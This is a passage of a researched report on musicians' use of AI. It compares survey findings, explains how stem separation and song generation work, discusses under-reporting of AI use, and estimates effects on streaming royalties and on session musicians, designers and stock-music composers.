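View counts allow a rough version of that comparison. W&V published the AI video for "The Witch and the Vampires" on 12 February 2024 and a live rehearsal of the song two weeks later. By early May the rehearsal had 624 views and the AI video had 240. The AI version of Jennie Moz-Art's "Melody of Your Soul" averaged 508 views a month against the original's 268, but the original had been online for almost two years, and most videos get their views early. The surveys also inflated the numbers. Of 244 views of "The Witch and the Vampires" over 89 days, 145 came during the six days when the researchers were collecting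 answers.

The team estimated that nine videos earned only 438 roubles, less than $5 at the exchange rate they use elsewhere. They multiplied about 3,000 views by the average payment for another Jennie Moz-Art song, some 14.5 kopecks a play. They then added 2,160.50 roubles for 149 views of out-takes, but at the same rate those views would earn 2,160.5 kopecks, or under 22 roubles. The total should therefore be about 460 roubles, not the published 2,598.85. For acts of this size, the videos served as promotion rather than a source of income, and might have drawn people to the songs.

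### Is promotion always the main use?

Promotion ranks lower in LANDR's figures than in Zvuk's. *New Study Reveals 87% of Producers Already Use AI Tools*, which the music-business site Ari's Take wrote with LANDR, reports totals for broad groups of uses. MEXC's *Here's What Musicians Are Really Using AI For* (2026) gives more detail on posts, but it deserves some caution because it is a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's site.

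| Use of AI | Share of LANDR's respondents |
|---|---|
| Any technical task, such as mixing or mastering | 79% |
| Any creative task, such as songwriting or vocals | 66% |
| Any visual or promotional task | 52% |
| Making cover art | 30% |
| Generating vocals, drums or other instruments | 29% |
| Finding ideas for social media | 19% |
| Writing bios, captions or descriptions | 17% |
| Producing an entire song | 13% |

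Promotion ranks first in Zvuk's survey, but not in every survey. In LANDR's, it comes third among the broad groups of uses, although cover art is as common as generating any part of the music and more than twice as common as producing a whole song. The two rankings could therefore be consistent if Zvuk asked about individual tasks, or if its respondents didn't think of automatic mastering as AI. Teosto also found that more musicians in Finland use AI to make music than to market it.

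Artwork was already a popular use of AI among musicians who used it in 2023. In July of that year, the music company Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, which places independent artists' songs on streaming services, surveyed artists who release their own music. The sample was 1,558 people in more than ten countries, according to Hypebot's *Believe and Tunecore study looks at how DIY Musicians view and use AI*. Music Business Worldwide's *27% of indie artists have used AI music tools* reports that 27% had used AI tools. Among those users, 57% had made artwork with AI, 37% had made promotional material and 20% had used it to engage with fans.

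About 15% of everyone surveyed used AI for artwork, half the 30% that LANDR found two years later. The two companies surveyed different people, so these figures don't show that use doubled. Among AI users, the share was lower in LANDR's survey, at about 34% (30 out of 87) compared with 57%. LANDR counted mastering and other technical work as AI use, so its AI users include many people who have never generated a picture.

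Artwork may also have become popular early because in 2023, when TuneCore ran its survey, musicians could get a usable cover from AI much more easily than a usable song. Image generators had been available to the public since 2022, but Suno's web version and Udio didn't yet exist. This can't explain the Zvuk result, since by April 2026 musicians could generate songs as easily as pictures. Habit might explain part of the Zvuk result.

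### Does AI win because it is cheaper?

Musicians have good reason to save money. In Prey and de Rijk's survey, 77% earned less than €10,000 a year from music. Generating a cover with AI can save them a designer's fee, but the designer may lose a commission.

Low cost doesn't seem to be the only reason musicians use AI, because then the poorest musicians should use it most. In its study for Moises, Water & Music instead found that professionals used AI more than hobbyists and were twice as likely to spend $50 or more a month on it.

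But professionals may also release more music. At $50 a month, a musician who releases three singles a year pays $200 in subscriptions per single, while one who releases a single every month pays $50. A busy professional could therefore spend more on AI than a hobbyist and still be using it to save money. The $50 also covers every AI tool the musician uses, including those for sound.

A fair test of whether musicians use AI covers to save money would compare richer and poorer musicians who release equally often. If the poorer ones used AI covers no more than the others, cost would look less important. It would also look less important if most users of AI covers had previously made their own or asked a friend, because they would have little money to save. The band In Progress drew its own sketch, so AI probably saved it some fiddly editing but not a designer's fee.

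### Does it supply skills and time that musicians lack?

In *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI*, LANDR executive Rowland (2025) reports that respondents said the benefit they valued most was filling gaps in their skills. MEXC's repost puts the share at 38%, with working faster and automating disliked tasks close behind. LANDR sells AI tools to the people it surveyed, and their answers concern AI in general, so they don't establish why anyone used it to make a cover.

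The use of song generators is better evidence that musicians use AI where they lack skills. Rowland reports that 51% of beginners used them, compared with about one in four professionals. Beginners have more gaps in their musical skills. Professionals may be no better than beginners at drawing or editing video, so both groups would have the same reason to use AI for covers and clips. This also explains how professionals can use song generators less than beginners but use AI more overall.

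Almost a third of respondents in Berklee's study (32.7%) had published something with AI-generated music as the final soundtrack. This may be the same behaviour in reverse, since a video maker who can't compose has as much reason to generate music as a composer who can't draw has to generate pictures. But most respondents also used their own music, so only a breakdown by profession could show whether people turn to AI for the part they can't do.

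If musicians with design training generated covers as often as everyone else, lack of skill couldn't be the main reason for using AI, and lack of time would become more likely. The HSE experiment also shows that AI doesn't remove the need for skill. Viktor Smurt didn't have to draw or film, but he still had to judge images and edit them into a video.

Saving time doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Communicating with fans takes up part of musicians' days, yet 89% of Prey and de Rijk's respondents used no AI or automation when interacting with fans online. Their survey took place a year before Zvuk's, and replying to a fan is different from drafting a post, but if musicians only wanted to save time, more of them should have automated these interactions.

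### Do musicians have less at stake in a cover?

Perhaps musicians keep AI away from work they regard as part of themselves. Princesval reports that over 70% of LANDR's respondents felt positive about AI for technical or promotional tasks, but only 46% did for creative ones. Kill the DJ's *Nearly 50% Musicians Would Use AI to Write Songs, New Survey Finds* describes a similar gap in the distributor Ditto's survey of 1,200 independent musicians, in which 77% would use AI for album artwork and 47.1% would consider it for songwriting.

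The *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* describes much the same division. According to Hypebot's (2026) summary, musicians use AI for scheduling, drafting emails and editing clips, but do the songwriting, singing and direct contact with fans themselves. That would explain why so few of Prey and de Rijk's musicians automated their conversations, however long these took.

LANDR's respondents' actual use of AI fits less well. More of them used it for creative tasks (66%) than for visual and promotional ones (52%), and the share who used it creatively was 20 points higher than the share who felt positive about doing so. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least a fifth of respondents used AI creatively despite not feeling positive about it. Some of that use may be minor, such as asking for a rhyme or a chord while still writing the song themselves.

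Musicians may also be thinking of their listeners. Residents of large Russian cities received AI visuals better than any other use of AI in a poll, with 48% in favour, according to Piter.tv's *Более 75% слушателей захотели знать о маркировке ИИ музыки*. A musician who doesn't mind generating songs but fears the audience's reaction would limit AI to covers, video and posts, just as one who feels that only the song is personal would.

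Artists who treat the cover as part of the work could help separate these motives from lack of skill. A singer who can't draw but has built a career around a particular visual style needs as much help with pictures as other musicians who can't draw, but has much more to lose from a generic cover. If such singers used AI covers just as freely as those other musicians, that would count against the idea that musicians protect what feels personal.

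## How much AI goes into the music itself?

Musicians who use AI on the music itself mostly use it to take apart or clean up recordings that people have made. Far fewer generate a whole song. In three surveys from late 2025, 6% to 16% of all respondents had done so. The true share may be higher because some musicians don't disclose it, but nobody has measured how much higher.

### How a model isolates a voice

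Stem separation, which splits a finished recording into parts such as voice, drums and bass, is a typical assistive use of AI. Solovyev, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Music-Source-Separation-Training (MSST)*, write the mix as a sum of its stems:

*x*(*t*) = *s*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*) + … + *s*ₙ(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the mix at time *t* and each *s* is one stem. Recovering the stems from the mix is hard because many sets of stems give the same total, just as 10 can be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. To choose between them, a model has to learn what voices and drums usually sound like, which requires songs whose separate tracks still exist.

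Researchers have few such songs, partly because of licensing restrictions. The standard collection, MUSDB18, holds 150 songs, or about ten hours of music, and Moises released another 240 in 2023. Developers get more out of these collections by combining parts of different songs. Magron, Serizel and Douwes (2026), in *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research*, make their training examples this way:

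1. The software takes a voice, a bass line, a drum part and a track of other instruments from different songs, and cuts a random three-second piece from each.
2. It changes the loudness of each piece and drops about one piece in ten, so that the model also meets mixes in which an instrument is silent.
3. It adds the pieces together to make a mix.
4. The model tries to extract one stem, such as the voice.
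5. The software compares the attempt with the real voice and adjusts the model's settings to reduce the difference.

Each round of training uses 20,000 examples. The singer and the drummer usually perform in different keys and at different speeds, but Magron and colleagues cite evidence that this mismatch improves the results. *SubRoformer*, a paper from November 2026, still describes training on randomly combined stems.

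Many models extract the voice with a mask. The software first turns the mix into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The simplest models then predict what proportion of each cell to keep, from 0 to 1. A cell full of a sung vowel might get 0.9 and one full of cymbal 0.05. Multiplying the spectrogram by this mask and turning the result back into sound leaves mostly the voice. Some of the cymbal remains wherever it shares a cell with the singer. The simple mask also can't correct the timing of the sound waves, which newer models adjust.

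Researchers score the result by comparing the energy of the true voice with the energy of the error. Magron and colleagues list BS-RoFormer, the strongest model in their comparison, at 12.7 decibels on vocals when trained with extra private data. At that score the voice has about 19 times as much energy as the error. When trained on the public songs alone, the model scored 10.7 decibels, or about 12 times.

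The best-known musical result is "Now and Then", the last Beatles song, which Kill the DJ lists among the successes of AI in music. John Lennon had recorded it at home in the 1970s, with his piano partly covering his voice. The AI separated the voice from the piano but didn't compose or sing anything. Paul McCartney and Ringo Starr built a new recording around the voice for release in 2023.

### How a written request becomes a song

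Suno and Udio haven't published technical reports on their song generators, as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. Several systems with published designs divide the work between a planner, which decides what should happen in the song, and a renderer, which produces the sound. Gong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Step 1.5*, describe one that anyone can download. If a musician asks it for a sad synth-pop song about the last tram, it works roughly as follows:

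1. A language model expands the request into a plan with a tempo, a key, a length, a structure, lyrics and a fuller description of the style.
2. The same model writes a series of codes that sketch how the music unfolds. It writes five codes for each second, choosing each from about 64,000, so a four-minute song takes 1,200.
3. A diffusion model starts from random noise, as an image generator does, and removes it in four to eight steps, guided by the plan and the codes. To save work, it handles a compressed form of the sound, with 1,600 numbers a second instead of 96,000.
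4. A decoder expands the result into stereo audio.

A four-minute track takes about a second to generate on a data-centre chip. However, dividing the work between a planner and a renderer can make the output worse unless the renderer's training prepares it for the planner's errors. Modrzejewski and colleagues explain that the renderer learns from accurate plans, which developers extract from real songs, but in use it receives the planner's imperfect ones.

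Gong and colleagues trained their system on 27 million samples, and other AI models wrote the descriptions that link the sound to words. One stage of training added 6 million stem-separated tracks, so stem separation helped build the song generator. The finished system can also extract a stem from a song. "Assistive" and "generative" therefore describe ways of using the software better than they describe types of software.

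The songwriter Lauren Christy, who has written for Avril Lavigne and Britney Spears, used AI to make a demo, the rough recording that a writer sends to a singer. According to The Decoder's *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"*, a summary of reporting by Rolling Stone in 2026, a "big star" texted her to ask for new songs. Christy fed her own lyrics and chords into an AI tool and sent back a polished demo almost at once, and the star wanted to record it. If the star sings it with a live band, the release may contain no generated sound, although AI supplied the arrangement that persuaded the star.

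Some writers doubt that the line between assistance and generation matters. *Dream machine* (2026) calls the purely human track a fallacy, because producers already correct voices with Auto-Tune and use software to move drum hits onto the beat. Saving Country Music's *No, AI Is Not "Just Like AutoTune"* objects that Auto-Tune needs a person to sing, while Suno doesn't. This is a good objection when AI generates the whole song, but it is less helpful when a guitarist writes and plays a song and generates the drums.

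### How many musicians do each

Survey organisers often report uses of AI only as shares of AI users. In *Tools, Not Tricks*, the Moises study, the 71% for stem separation and 24% for full songs are shares of the 1,021 people who had used AI for music-related work in the past year. Among all 1,525 respondents, the shares are about 47% and 16%, counting those who reported no AI use as having done neither. The table shows each survey's figures on both bases, with "about" marking the converted ones.

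| Use | Survey | Share of AI users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating stems | Water & Music for Moises | 71% | about 47% |
| Separating stems | Tracklib | 75% | about 24% |
| Separating stems | Muse Group | 38% | about 20% (about 26% of those familiar with AI features) |
| Generating a backing track | Water & Music for Moises | 40% | about 27% |
| Using a song generator for any purpose | LANDR | about 33% | 29% |
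| Generating a full song | Water & Music for Moises | 24% | about 16% |
| Generating a full song | LANDR | about 15% | 13% |
| Generating a full song | Tracklib | about 19% | 6% |

Water & Music calls stem separation AI's "killer app" for musicians, but most of its respondents came through Moises, whose app separates stems. Tracklib's followers also have a particular use for it, since producers who sample old records often want only the voice or the drums. In Muse Group's survey of a more mixed public, stem separation came fourth. Cleaning up audio came first, at 54%, followed by generating ideas for melodies, chords, beats or lyrics, at 46%. Muse Group doesn't state how many people these percentages are based on, but all ten that it published fit a group of 641, nearly all of the 653 who had recently used an AI feature. On that basis, about 26% of the people familiar with AI features had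 separated stems, or about 20% of the whole sample if nobody else had.

The figures for full songs are closer together, ranging from 15% to 24% of AI users, even though one company sells human-made samples and another sells AI tools.

LANDR's 29% is a share of all 1,241 respondents, and most of that 29% wanted parts of a song. According to Ari's Take, between 16% and 18% of respondents had generated vocals, instrumentals or beats for an arrangement they already had. Rowland quotes one respondent who uses AI "as if it was a band of session musicians" and another who generates voices because "my singing is terrible".

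Song generators were used by 51% of beginners, about a quarter of professionals, and 29% of all respondents. If everyone who wasn't a beginner used them at the professionals' rate, beginners would make up only about 15% of the sample, and about three in four users of song generators would not be beginners.

### Where musicians stop

Muse Group asked all of its roughly 1,240 respondents which uses of AI they found acceptable. Cleaning up audio had the most support (70%), followed by help with practice (68%) and transcribing a recording into notes (58%). Suggesting chords was acceptable to 54% and generating lyrics to 37%. Letting AI finish a song was acceptable to 32% and unacceptable to 30%, while most of the others said it depended.

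Muse Group's best-known figure, that 82% of musicians don't want AI generating their music, is harder to defend. The company asked respondents to pick one option for AI's place in their work, and 18% picked generation that they could guide and edit. The 82% is everyone else, including 3% who weren't sure and 28% who picked technical tasks and practice support, an option that doesn't rule anything out. When asked directly about generative AI in the same survey, 67% were open to it and 17% were opposed. So at least 49% of respondents were open to generative AI but still counted in the 82%.

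The survey does show that generation is few musicians' first choice. Tracklib measured opposition to it more directly. Coincidentally, the figure was also 82%, the share of its producers who opposed generating full songs from text prompts, while 57% favoured assistive uses such as stem separation and mastering. Those producers follow a company that sells an alternative to AI music, so opposition is probably higher among them than among musicians in general. The two surveys may also differ because "generative AI" in Muse Group's question could mean a drum pattern, while Tracklib asked about an entire song.

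People aged 18 to 24 were the most wary of AI features in Muse Group's survey. In that group, 28% were opposed to them, compared with 9% of those aged 25 to 34, and only 26% were very open to them, about half the rate in the older groups. The youngest group had about 200 people, so chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Unfamiliarity isn't a good explanation either, since 74% of the group knew such features somewhat or very well. Still, 57% were at least somewhat open to them.

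This wariness is compatible with the enthusiasm of LANDR's beginners, because beginners can be any age. In the Moises survey, 61% of respondents were 45 or older. Career hopes could explain some of the difference in attitude, since a 20-year-old may want a musical career that AI could threaten, while someone who takes up songwriting after retiring has no such career at stake. Muse Group didn't publish the young musicians' reasons.

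The Sound On Sound survey did ask what limited people's use of AI. Inglis reports that more than a third worried about losing their creative intent or individuality. Nearly as many had ethical doubts, about the unsettled law or exploiting the musicians whose work trained the system. More than a quarter thought the tools weren't yet good enough for professional work, often because the results were bland. Better software could fix the quality problem and perhaps ease some of the worry about creative intent or individuality, but it could not remove the ethical doubts.

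Such worries don't necessarily stop people from using AI. In the Moises survey, 58% of AI users were concerned about authenticity and 55% about copyright, while only 30% and 21% of non-users gave these as reasons for not using AI. Water & Music suggests that users have had more occasion to think about the problems. But it asked users about their "concerns" and non-users about "barriers", and a concern isn't necessarily a barrier, so the difference in wording could explain much of the gap.

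### Who keeps quiet

Musicians who use AI in ways their colleagues or listeners object to have a reason not to mention it. Sonarworks interviewed more than 100 industry professionals and music consumers for a study in 2025. Its chief executive, Helmuts Bems, said in *You Are Somehow a Villain If You Use It* (Bova, 2025) that professionals with deadlines had mostly tried AI and found it helpful but didn't want to discuss it publicly. He had also heard many anecdotes about artists who submitted AI-generated songs as their own without the label noticing. Bems gave no percentages, and his company sells an AI voice product, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that secret use is widespread.

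Rolling Stone reports that hitmakers also keep quiet about using AI. According to The Decoder's summary, top producers and songwriters use song generators heavily but fear a backlash like the one the singer Teddy Swims faced after he admitted using AI. The major labels have no reliable software for detecting AI music and rely on an honour system. Michelle Lewis, co-founder of the advocacy group Songwriters of North America, says songwriters privately call the tools "kind of awesome", partly because they can write alone and keep the whole copyright.

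The boldest estimate comes from Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime sound engineer, who thinks more than half of sample-based hip-hop now uses AI-generated imitations of old soul records. Only 6% of Tracklib's producers used prompt-based song tools, but he could still be right, because a few busy producers can make a large share of the tracks. Producers who generate a few seconds of fake 1960s soul might also not think of it as generating a song. Surveys of musicians are a poor guide to how much AI people hear, because a few musicians can make much of what people listen to, and a survey of 1,000 may include no hitmakers.

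Insiders disagree about how common AI use is. Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, has said that every producer and songwriter he works with uses AI. Herstand, in *AI Music Is An Abomination*, calls this "patently false" and cites a studio he had just worked in and many songwriters he knows. Both men are describing people in their own circles. Mason may be counting uses such as cleaning up a vocal, and Herstand's friends have a reason not to tell him if they use Suno, since he calls AI music an abomination.

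Some musicians talk openly about AI use. The songwriter Trannie Anderson calls AI "ubiquitous" in Nashville, according to Futurism's *The San Francisco Sound*, which summarizes reporting by The Verge. The country singer Joe Nichols has said publicly that songwriters there use Suno to make the demos they pitch to artists, as Saving Country Music reports. Musicians may find it easier to admit using AI on a demo than on a release, since the public never hears the demo.

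Surveys differ widely on how many musicians would conceal their use of AI. Only 6% of the Sound On Sound respondents said they would prefer to hide it. In an older survey of 1,141 musicians by the rehearsal-studio company Pirate, which Sound On Sound reported, 53% said that worry about their audience's reaction would keep them from declaring it. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the Sound On Sound respondents favoured admitting to AI use if asked, and they would stay silent if nobody asked.

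### What concealment would do to the figures

Musicians who keep quiet about using AI in public may still answer a survey truthfully, because an anonymous form carries little risk. A songwriter who tells a reporter that the tools are awesome may well report using them. But people also shade their answers to look better, even when nobody can identify them, which researchers call social desirability bias. It should affect answers about composing more than answers about cover art, because musicians are judged on their songs and seldom on who made the cover.

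If a share *h* of the people who have used AI for a task deny it, and nobody claims a use falsely, then

reported share = true share × (1 − *h*)

Suppose 40% of musicians have used AI to generate cover art and 40% have used it to generate part of a song. If, of those who did, one in twenty denies using it for cover art and four in ten deny using it for music, the survey will show 38% for cover art and 24% for music. Promotional use would then appear 14 points more common than musical use, even though the two were equally common.

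In LANDR's results, 30% reported using AI for cover art, 29% for generating some part of the music and 13% for generating entire songs. Assuming everyone was honest about cover art, generating some part of the music was actually more common if just 4% of those who had done it denied it. The lower ranking of entire songs is more secure, because 57% of the people who had generated one would have had to deny it for the true figure to reach 30%.

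Concealment would have much less effect on the total number of AI users, because a musician who hides a generated chorus but admits to a generated cover still counts as a user. Zvuk's 85% could therefore be about right even if its ranking, with covers, video and posts first, were wrong. Zvuk's respondents may also have had more reason for caution than LANDR's, because Zvuk is a streaming service and musicians need such services to carry their songs. It is unknown whether Zvuk promised them anonymity.

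No published study appears to have measured whether musicians under-report their use of AI. The nearest evidence is about students. *Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI, on the theory that people are franker about others. KQED reports that the figure for peers was 30 percentage points higher, and notes that students may be under-reporting their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* attributes the gap to students' reluctance to admit using AI, even anonymously. Mason, Young Guru and anyone else who estimates other musicians' use of AI may also be overestimating it.

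A list experiment avoids that problem. The organiser randomly splits respondents into two halves and shows the first half four harmless statements, such as "I have played outdoors". The second half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have released a song with AI-generated vocals". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, so no one has to admit to any particular one. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of the second half have released such a song. The Cheat Sheet's *Research: AI Cheating is Nearly 3x What Students Admit* describes a list experiment that found almost three times as many students cheating with AI as direct questions did.

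That multiple can't be applied to musicians, who break no rule by generating a chorus, but Zvuk could use the same method. It could run one list for composing and another for cover art, and compare each result with the answer to a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, and counts that typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error would be about 12 points, against about 3 for a direct question. The lists could detect concealment on the scale found among students, but not the 4% that would be enough to reverse LANDR's ranking.

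## Has AI cut musicians' income?

There is little sign so far that AI has lowered most musicians' income, although many musicians expect it to. Insiders describe losses mainly among people whom songwriters and producers used to hire, but nobody quoted has estimated the size of those losses. AI songs can also reduce the royalties of artists who never use AI, but the reduction is small at AI songs' current share of listening.

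### What musicians expect

PRS for Music, the British rights society, published a survey of more than 2,630 members in January 2026. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) reports that 79% were worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five percentage points since August 2023. Moore also reports that 76% agreed that AI could harm creators' livelihoods, up 7% (presumably also percentage points).

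Most of this worry predates the best-known song generators, Suno's web version and Udio. About 74% of members were already worried in August 2023, so their answers then can't have reflected income lost to those products. Learning more about the technology doesn't seem to have reassured members. Over 70% now say they better understand how AI makes music, 19 points more than in 2023.

The public is nearly as pessimistic. The streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries, and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

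### What musicians report

In the Moises study, Water & Music asked the 983 respondents who earn money from music to think about AI "as an industry-wide trend (whether or not you personally use AI)" and then asked them directly, "how has it affected your music-related income in the last 12 months?" Of these respondents, 26% said AI had raised their income and fewer than 4% said it had lowered it. Another 56% reported no change, and the remaining 14% or so weren't sure.

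This is compatible with the PRS survey, because PRS members were judging what AI might do to creators in general, while the Moises respondents were describing their own past year. A songwriter who has lost no income can still be worried. The surveys also reached different people, since PRS asked songwriters and composers who collect royalties and Moises asked mostly followers of an AI app. But even in the Moises study, some 370 AI users (37%) were concerned about job displacement, compared with fewer than 40 who reported a fall in income.

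Moises says the income upside outweighs the downside "6-to-1", but that ratio compares how many people gained and lost income, not how much they gained or lost. If 26 musicians each gained $100 and four each lost $1,000, the group would be $1,400 worse off, even though more than six times as many musicians gained as lost.

Another answer from the same study also makes the 26% look less reliable. Water & Music asked the 1,021 AI users to tick which of 16 outcomes AI had helped them achieve. Earning more income was apparently one of the 16, since Water & Music mentions it among the outcomes that ranked low. It wasn't among the ten most common, and the tenth, performing more live shows, was ticked by 11.9%. So at most about 120 AI users ticked higher income, yet about 256 people said in the income question that AI had raised their income. More than half of those 256 must either not use AI or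 not have ticked the box. Some may have been guessing about the industry, as the wording of the income question invited them to.

Income lost to AI is harder to notice than income gained from it, because a musician seldom learns why a client stopped calling. Musicians who had lost all their music income would also have been missing from the 983. The result is reasonable evidence that few of Moises' followers had noticed a loss by late 2025, but much weaker evidence about musicians in general.

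### How AI songs can lower other artists' royalties

Spotify sets aside roughly two-thirds of its music revenue for royalties, with about four-fifths of that going to recordings and one-fifth to songwriting. It divides the money according to each artist's share of all plays in a given month, which economists call the pro-rata rule, rather than paying a fixed price per play. Spotify says every major service does this.

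Suppose a service earns 1.5 million roubles in a month and sets aside 1 million for royalties. Its users play songs 10 million times that month, and 10,000 of those plays go to a singer who writes and records her own songs without AI. Her 0.1% share of the plays earns 1,000 roubles, before any label or distributor takes a cut. The table shows how 200,000 plays of AI songs could change that sum.

| What happens | Royalty pool (roubles) | All plays | Her plays | Her songs earn (roubles) |
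|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Bots add 200,000 plays of AI songs | 1,000,000 | 10,200,000 | 10,000 | about 980 |
| Listeners switch 200,000 plays to AI songs, 200 of them from her | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,800 | 980 |
| The same switch, but 1,000 of the plays come from her | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,000 | 900 |
| New subscribers play the AI songs and enlarge the pool by 3% | 1,030,000 | 10,200,000 | 10,000 | about 1,010 |

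In the second row her audience is as large as before, but she earns 2% less because the same money is split among more plays. As long as the pool stays the same size, human artists' combined income falls by the percentage of plays that go to AI songs. Individual artists can lose much more, as the fourth row shows. Someone who makes quiet piano music for studying is probably at more risk from song generators than a singer whose fans want to hear her in particular. The last row shows that AI could raise the income of the artist in the table if it brought in enough new subscribers.

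Bots appear in the table because fraud is a common reason for uploading AI songs. The Next Web (2026) describes how fraudsters generate thousands of songs, upload them in bulk and pay for automated plays, which draw money from the common pool.

User-centric sharing would limit the damage. Under this rule, a service divides each subscriber's payment only among the artists that subscriber plays, so a bot account could pass on no more than its own fee. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) nevertheless defends the pro-rata rule, showing that honesty is the best choice for every artist, whatever the others do, as long as fraud technology isn't too strong. The limit depends on the artists' real shares of plays. Cheap AI songs may push fraud towards that limit, since fake plays are presumably harder to spot when spread over thousands of tracks. Neither rule would compensate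 the singer if her listeners preferred AI songs.

### The study of July's releases

How much income a musician loses to AI songs depends on how often people and bots play them. A widely reported figure from August 2026, that almost 40% of the music released in July used AI, measures the share of releases, not how often they were played.

The figure comes from SubmitHub, a platform through which musicians send songs to playlists and blogs. Simpson reports in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* that the company ran its own detector, SH Labs, on more than a million tracks. The detector classed 23.2% as fully AI-generated and another 15.3% as containing AI-generated audio that people had modified or processed, for a total of 38.5%. "Used AI" here means that the detector found generated sound, so a song with only AI cover art, an AI video and chatbot-written captions wouldn't count,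 although these were the main uses in the Zvuk survey.

Detectors can mistake human recordings for AI-generated ones, because they tend to respond to traces that a generator's decoder leaves in the sound, and similar software can leave the same traces in a human recording. Simpson reports that 31% of the artists whose 2026 releases SubmitHub had flagged said they hadn't used AI. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) instead describes the 31% as the share of AI-generated songs that their submitters had tagged as not AI. Some of these people may be hiding their use of AI, and others may be telling the truth. If all of them were truthful and the same rate applied to July's releases, the 38.5% would fall to about 27%. SubmitHub also has a commercial interest in the subject, since other music companies, including Bandcamp, use its detector.

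It is unclear how SubmitHub chose its million tracks, which were only part of what came out. Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in July, more than half of its uploads, according to The Next Web. That implies up to about 5.5 million uploads in the month. Deezer's share of fully AI-generated music was more than twice SubmitHub's. The two companies used different detectors on different collections of songs, so it isn't possible to tell which share is closer to the truth for all releases.

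### Releases are not plays

A song counts as one release however many people play it. If 23 of 100 new songs are fully AI-generated and average ten plays each, while the human songs average 1,000, AI songs make up 23% of the releases but 0.3% of the plays. Their share of all listening would be even lower, because people also play songs from earlier years.

More than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music in spring 2026 were fully AI-generated, but they made up less than 0.5% of listening, according to the service's figures in AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. Deezer reported that AI music accounted for 1% to 3% of plays.

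Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of AI plays on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning they didn't come from real listeners, compared with 8% of plays across the whole catalogue. Deezer removes the fraudulent plays it finds before calculating royalties. If it found all of them, AI plays that earned money were roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays, and the singer who would have earned 1,000 roubles loses less than five. If it removed none, she loses between 10 and 30.

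The same figures suggest that most fraudulent streams go to music not made with AI. Fraudulent plays of AI music were at most about 2.6% of all plays (85% of 3%), while all fraudulent plays made up 8%, so at least two-thirds of the fraudulent plays went to other music.

AI's share of plays is rising, but genuine listening may not be rising as fast. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* reports that in November 2025 Deezer put AI at about 0.5% of plays, with up to 70% of those fraudulent. That left about 0.15% of plays from real listeners, the bottom of the range for the later figures. According to Wendel, Deezer's data show that 57% of users have fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, but one such track among several hundred adds few plays.

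Even a larger loss of royalties would hardly change many musicians' income. Prey and de Rijk found that streaming and social media contributed very little to artists' income in the five countries they studied. Fees for playing, recording and composing for other people matter more to many of them, and AI can threaten those fees even if AI music attracts no listeners.

### The people musicians used to hire

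A songwriter who generates a demo with AI doesn't need a band to record it. Michelle Lewis of Songwriters of North America says one attraction of Suno is not having to pay a producer. According to The Decoder's summary of Rolling Stone's reporting, session musicians who used to play on demos are getting fewer jobs, and so are studio assistants. The market for stock music, which smaller television productions use, is practically "toast". Lewis, who also works in children's animation, thinks AI could easily take over that field.

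These accounts come from people who know the trade, and they agree with one another. But they don't include figures for sessions or fees before and after song generators appeared. Television work can also shrink because broadcasters commission fewer programmes, and a composer who is getting less work might not be able to tell whether that or AI is the cause.

The nearest thing to a measurement is in the Moises study, where 19.7% of AI users (about 200 people, or 13% of the whole sample) said AI had helped them cut the cost of studio time or session musicians. The answer combines two kinds of spending and gives no amounts, so it can't show how much work session players lost. For example, a singer who cleans up a home recording with AI may save a day's studio hire without replacing any player. Session work was also the fourth most common role among the respondents, and fewer than 4% of all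 earners reported a fall in income, so few session players can have reported one. A breakdown of income changes by role would be more informative than either figure.

Almost a third of Berklee's respondents had published something with an AI-generated soundtrack, which is a warning sign for composers of stock music. Each soundtrack could mean a lost licence fee, but only if the maker would otherwise have paid for music.

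Cover designers' losses also depend on how many musicians used to pay for the work. LANDR's figure for AI cover art doesn't show how many of those musicians had previously hired anyone. Suppose 300 musicians in a group of 1,000 generate covers for three releases a year, and a designer would have charged 5,000 roubles for each. If one in five of the 300 used to pay a designer, designers lose 900,000 roubles a year, but if only one in 20 did, they lose 225,000. The fees and shares are invented, but they show that the popularity of AI covers is a poor guide to designers' losses until someone asks musicians whether they used to pay for covers.

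Video makers may lose some kinds of work but keep others, because an AI video still needs an editor. Musicians who can afford a video might hire an editor, and those who can't would probably never have commissioned a film shoot.

### Forecasts for Russia

Russian estimates of the damage are mostly predictions. In July 2026, for example, the business news outlet RBC reported in *Пермские музыкальные лейблы могут терять до 10 млн руб. в год* that record labels in Perm, a city near the Urals, could lose up to 10 million roubles a year because of AI, and that losses across the industry could reach about 20% of revenue. These figures are forecasts by people in the trade, not losses recorded in the labels' accounts. It is unclear whether the 10 million roubles applies to each label or to all of them together.

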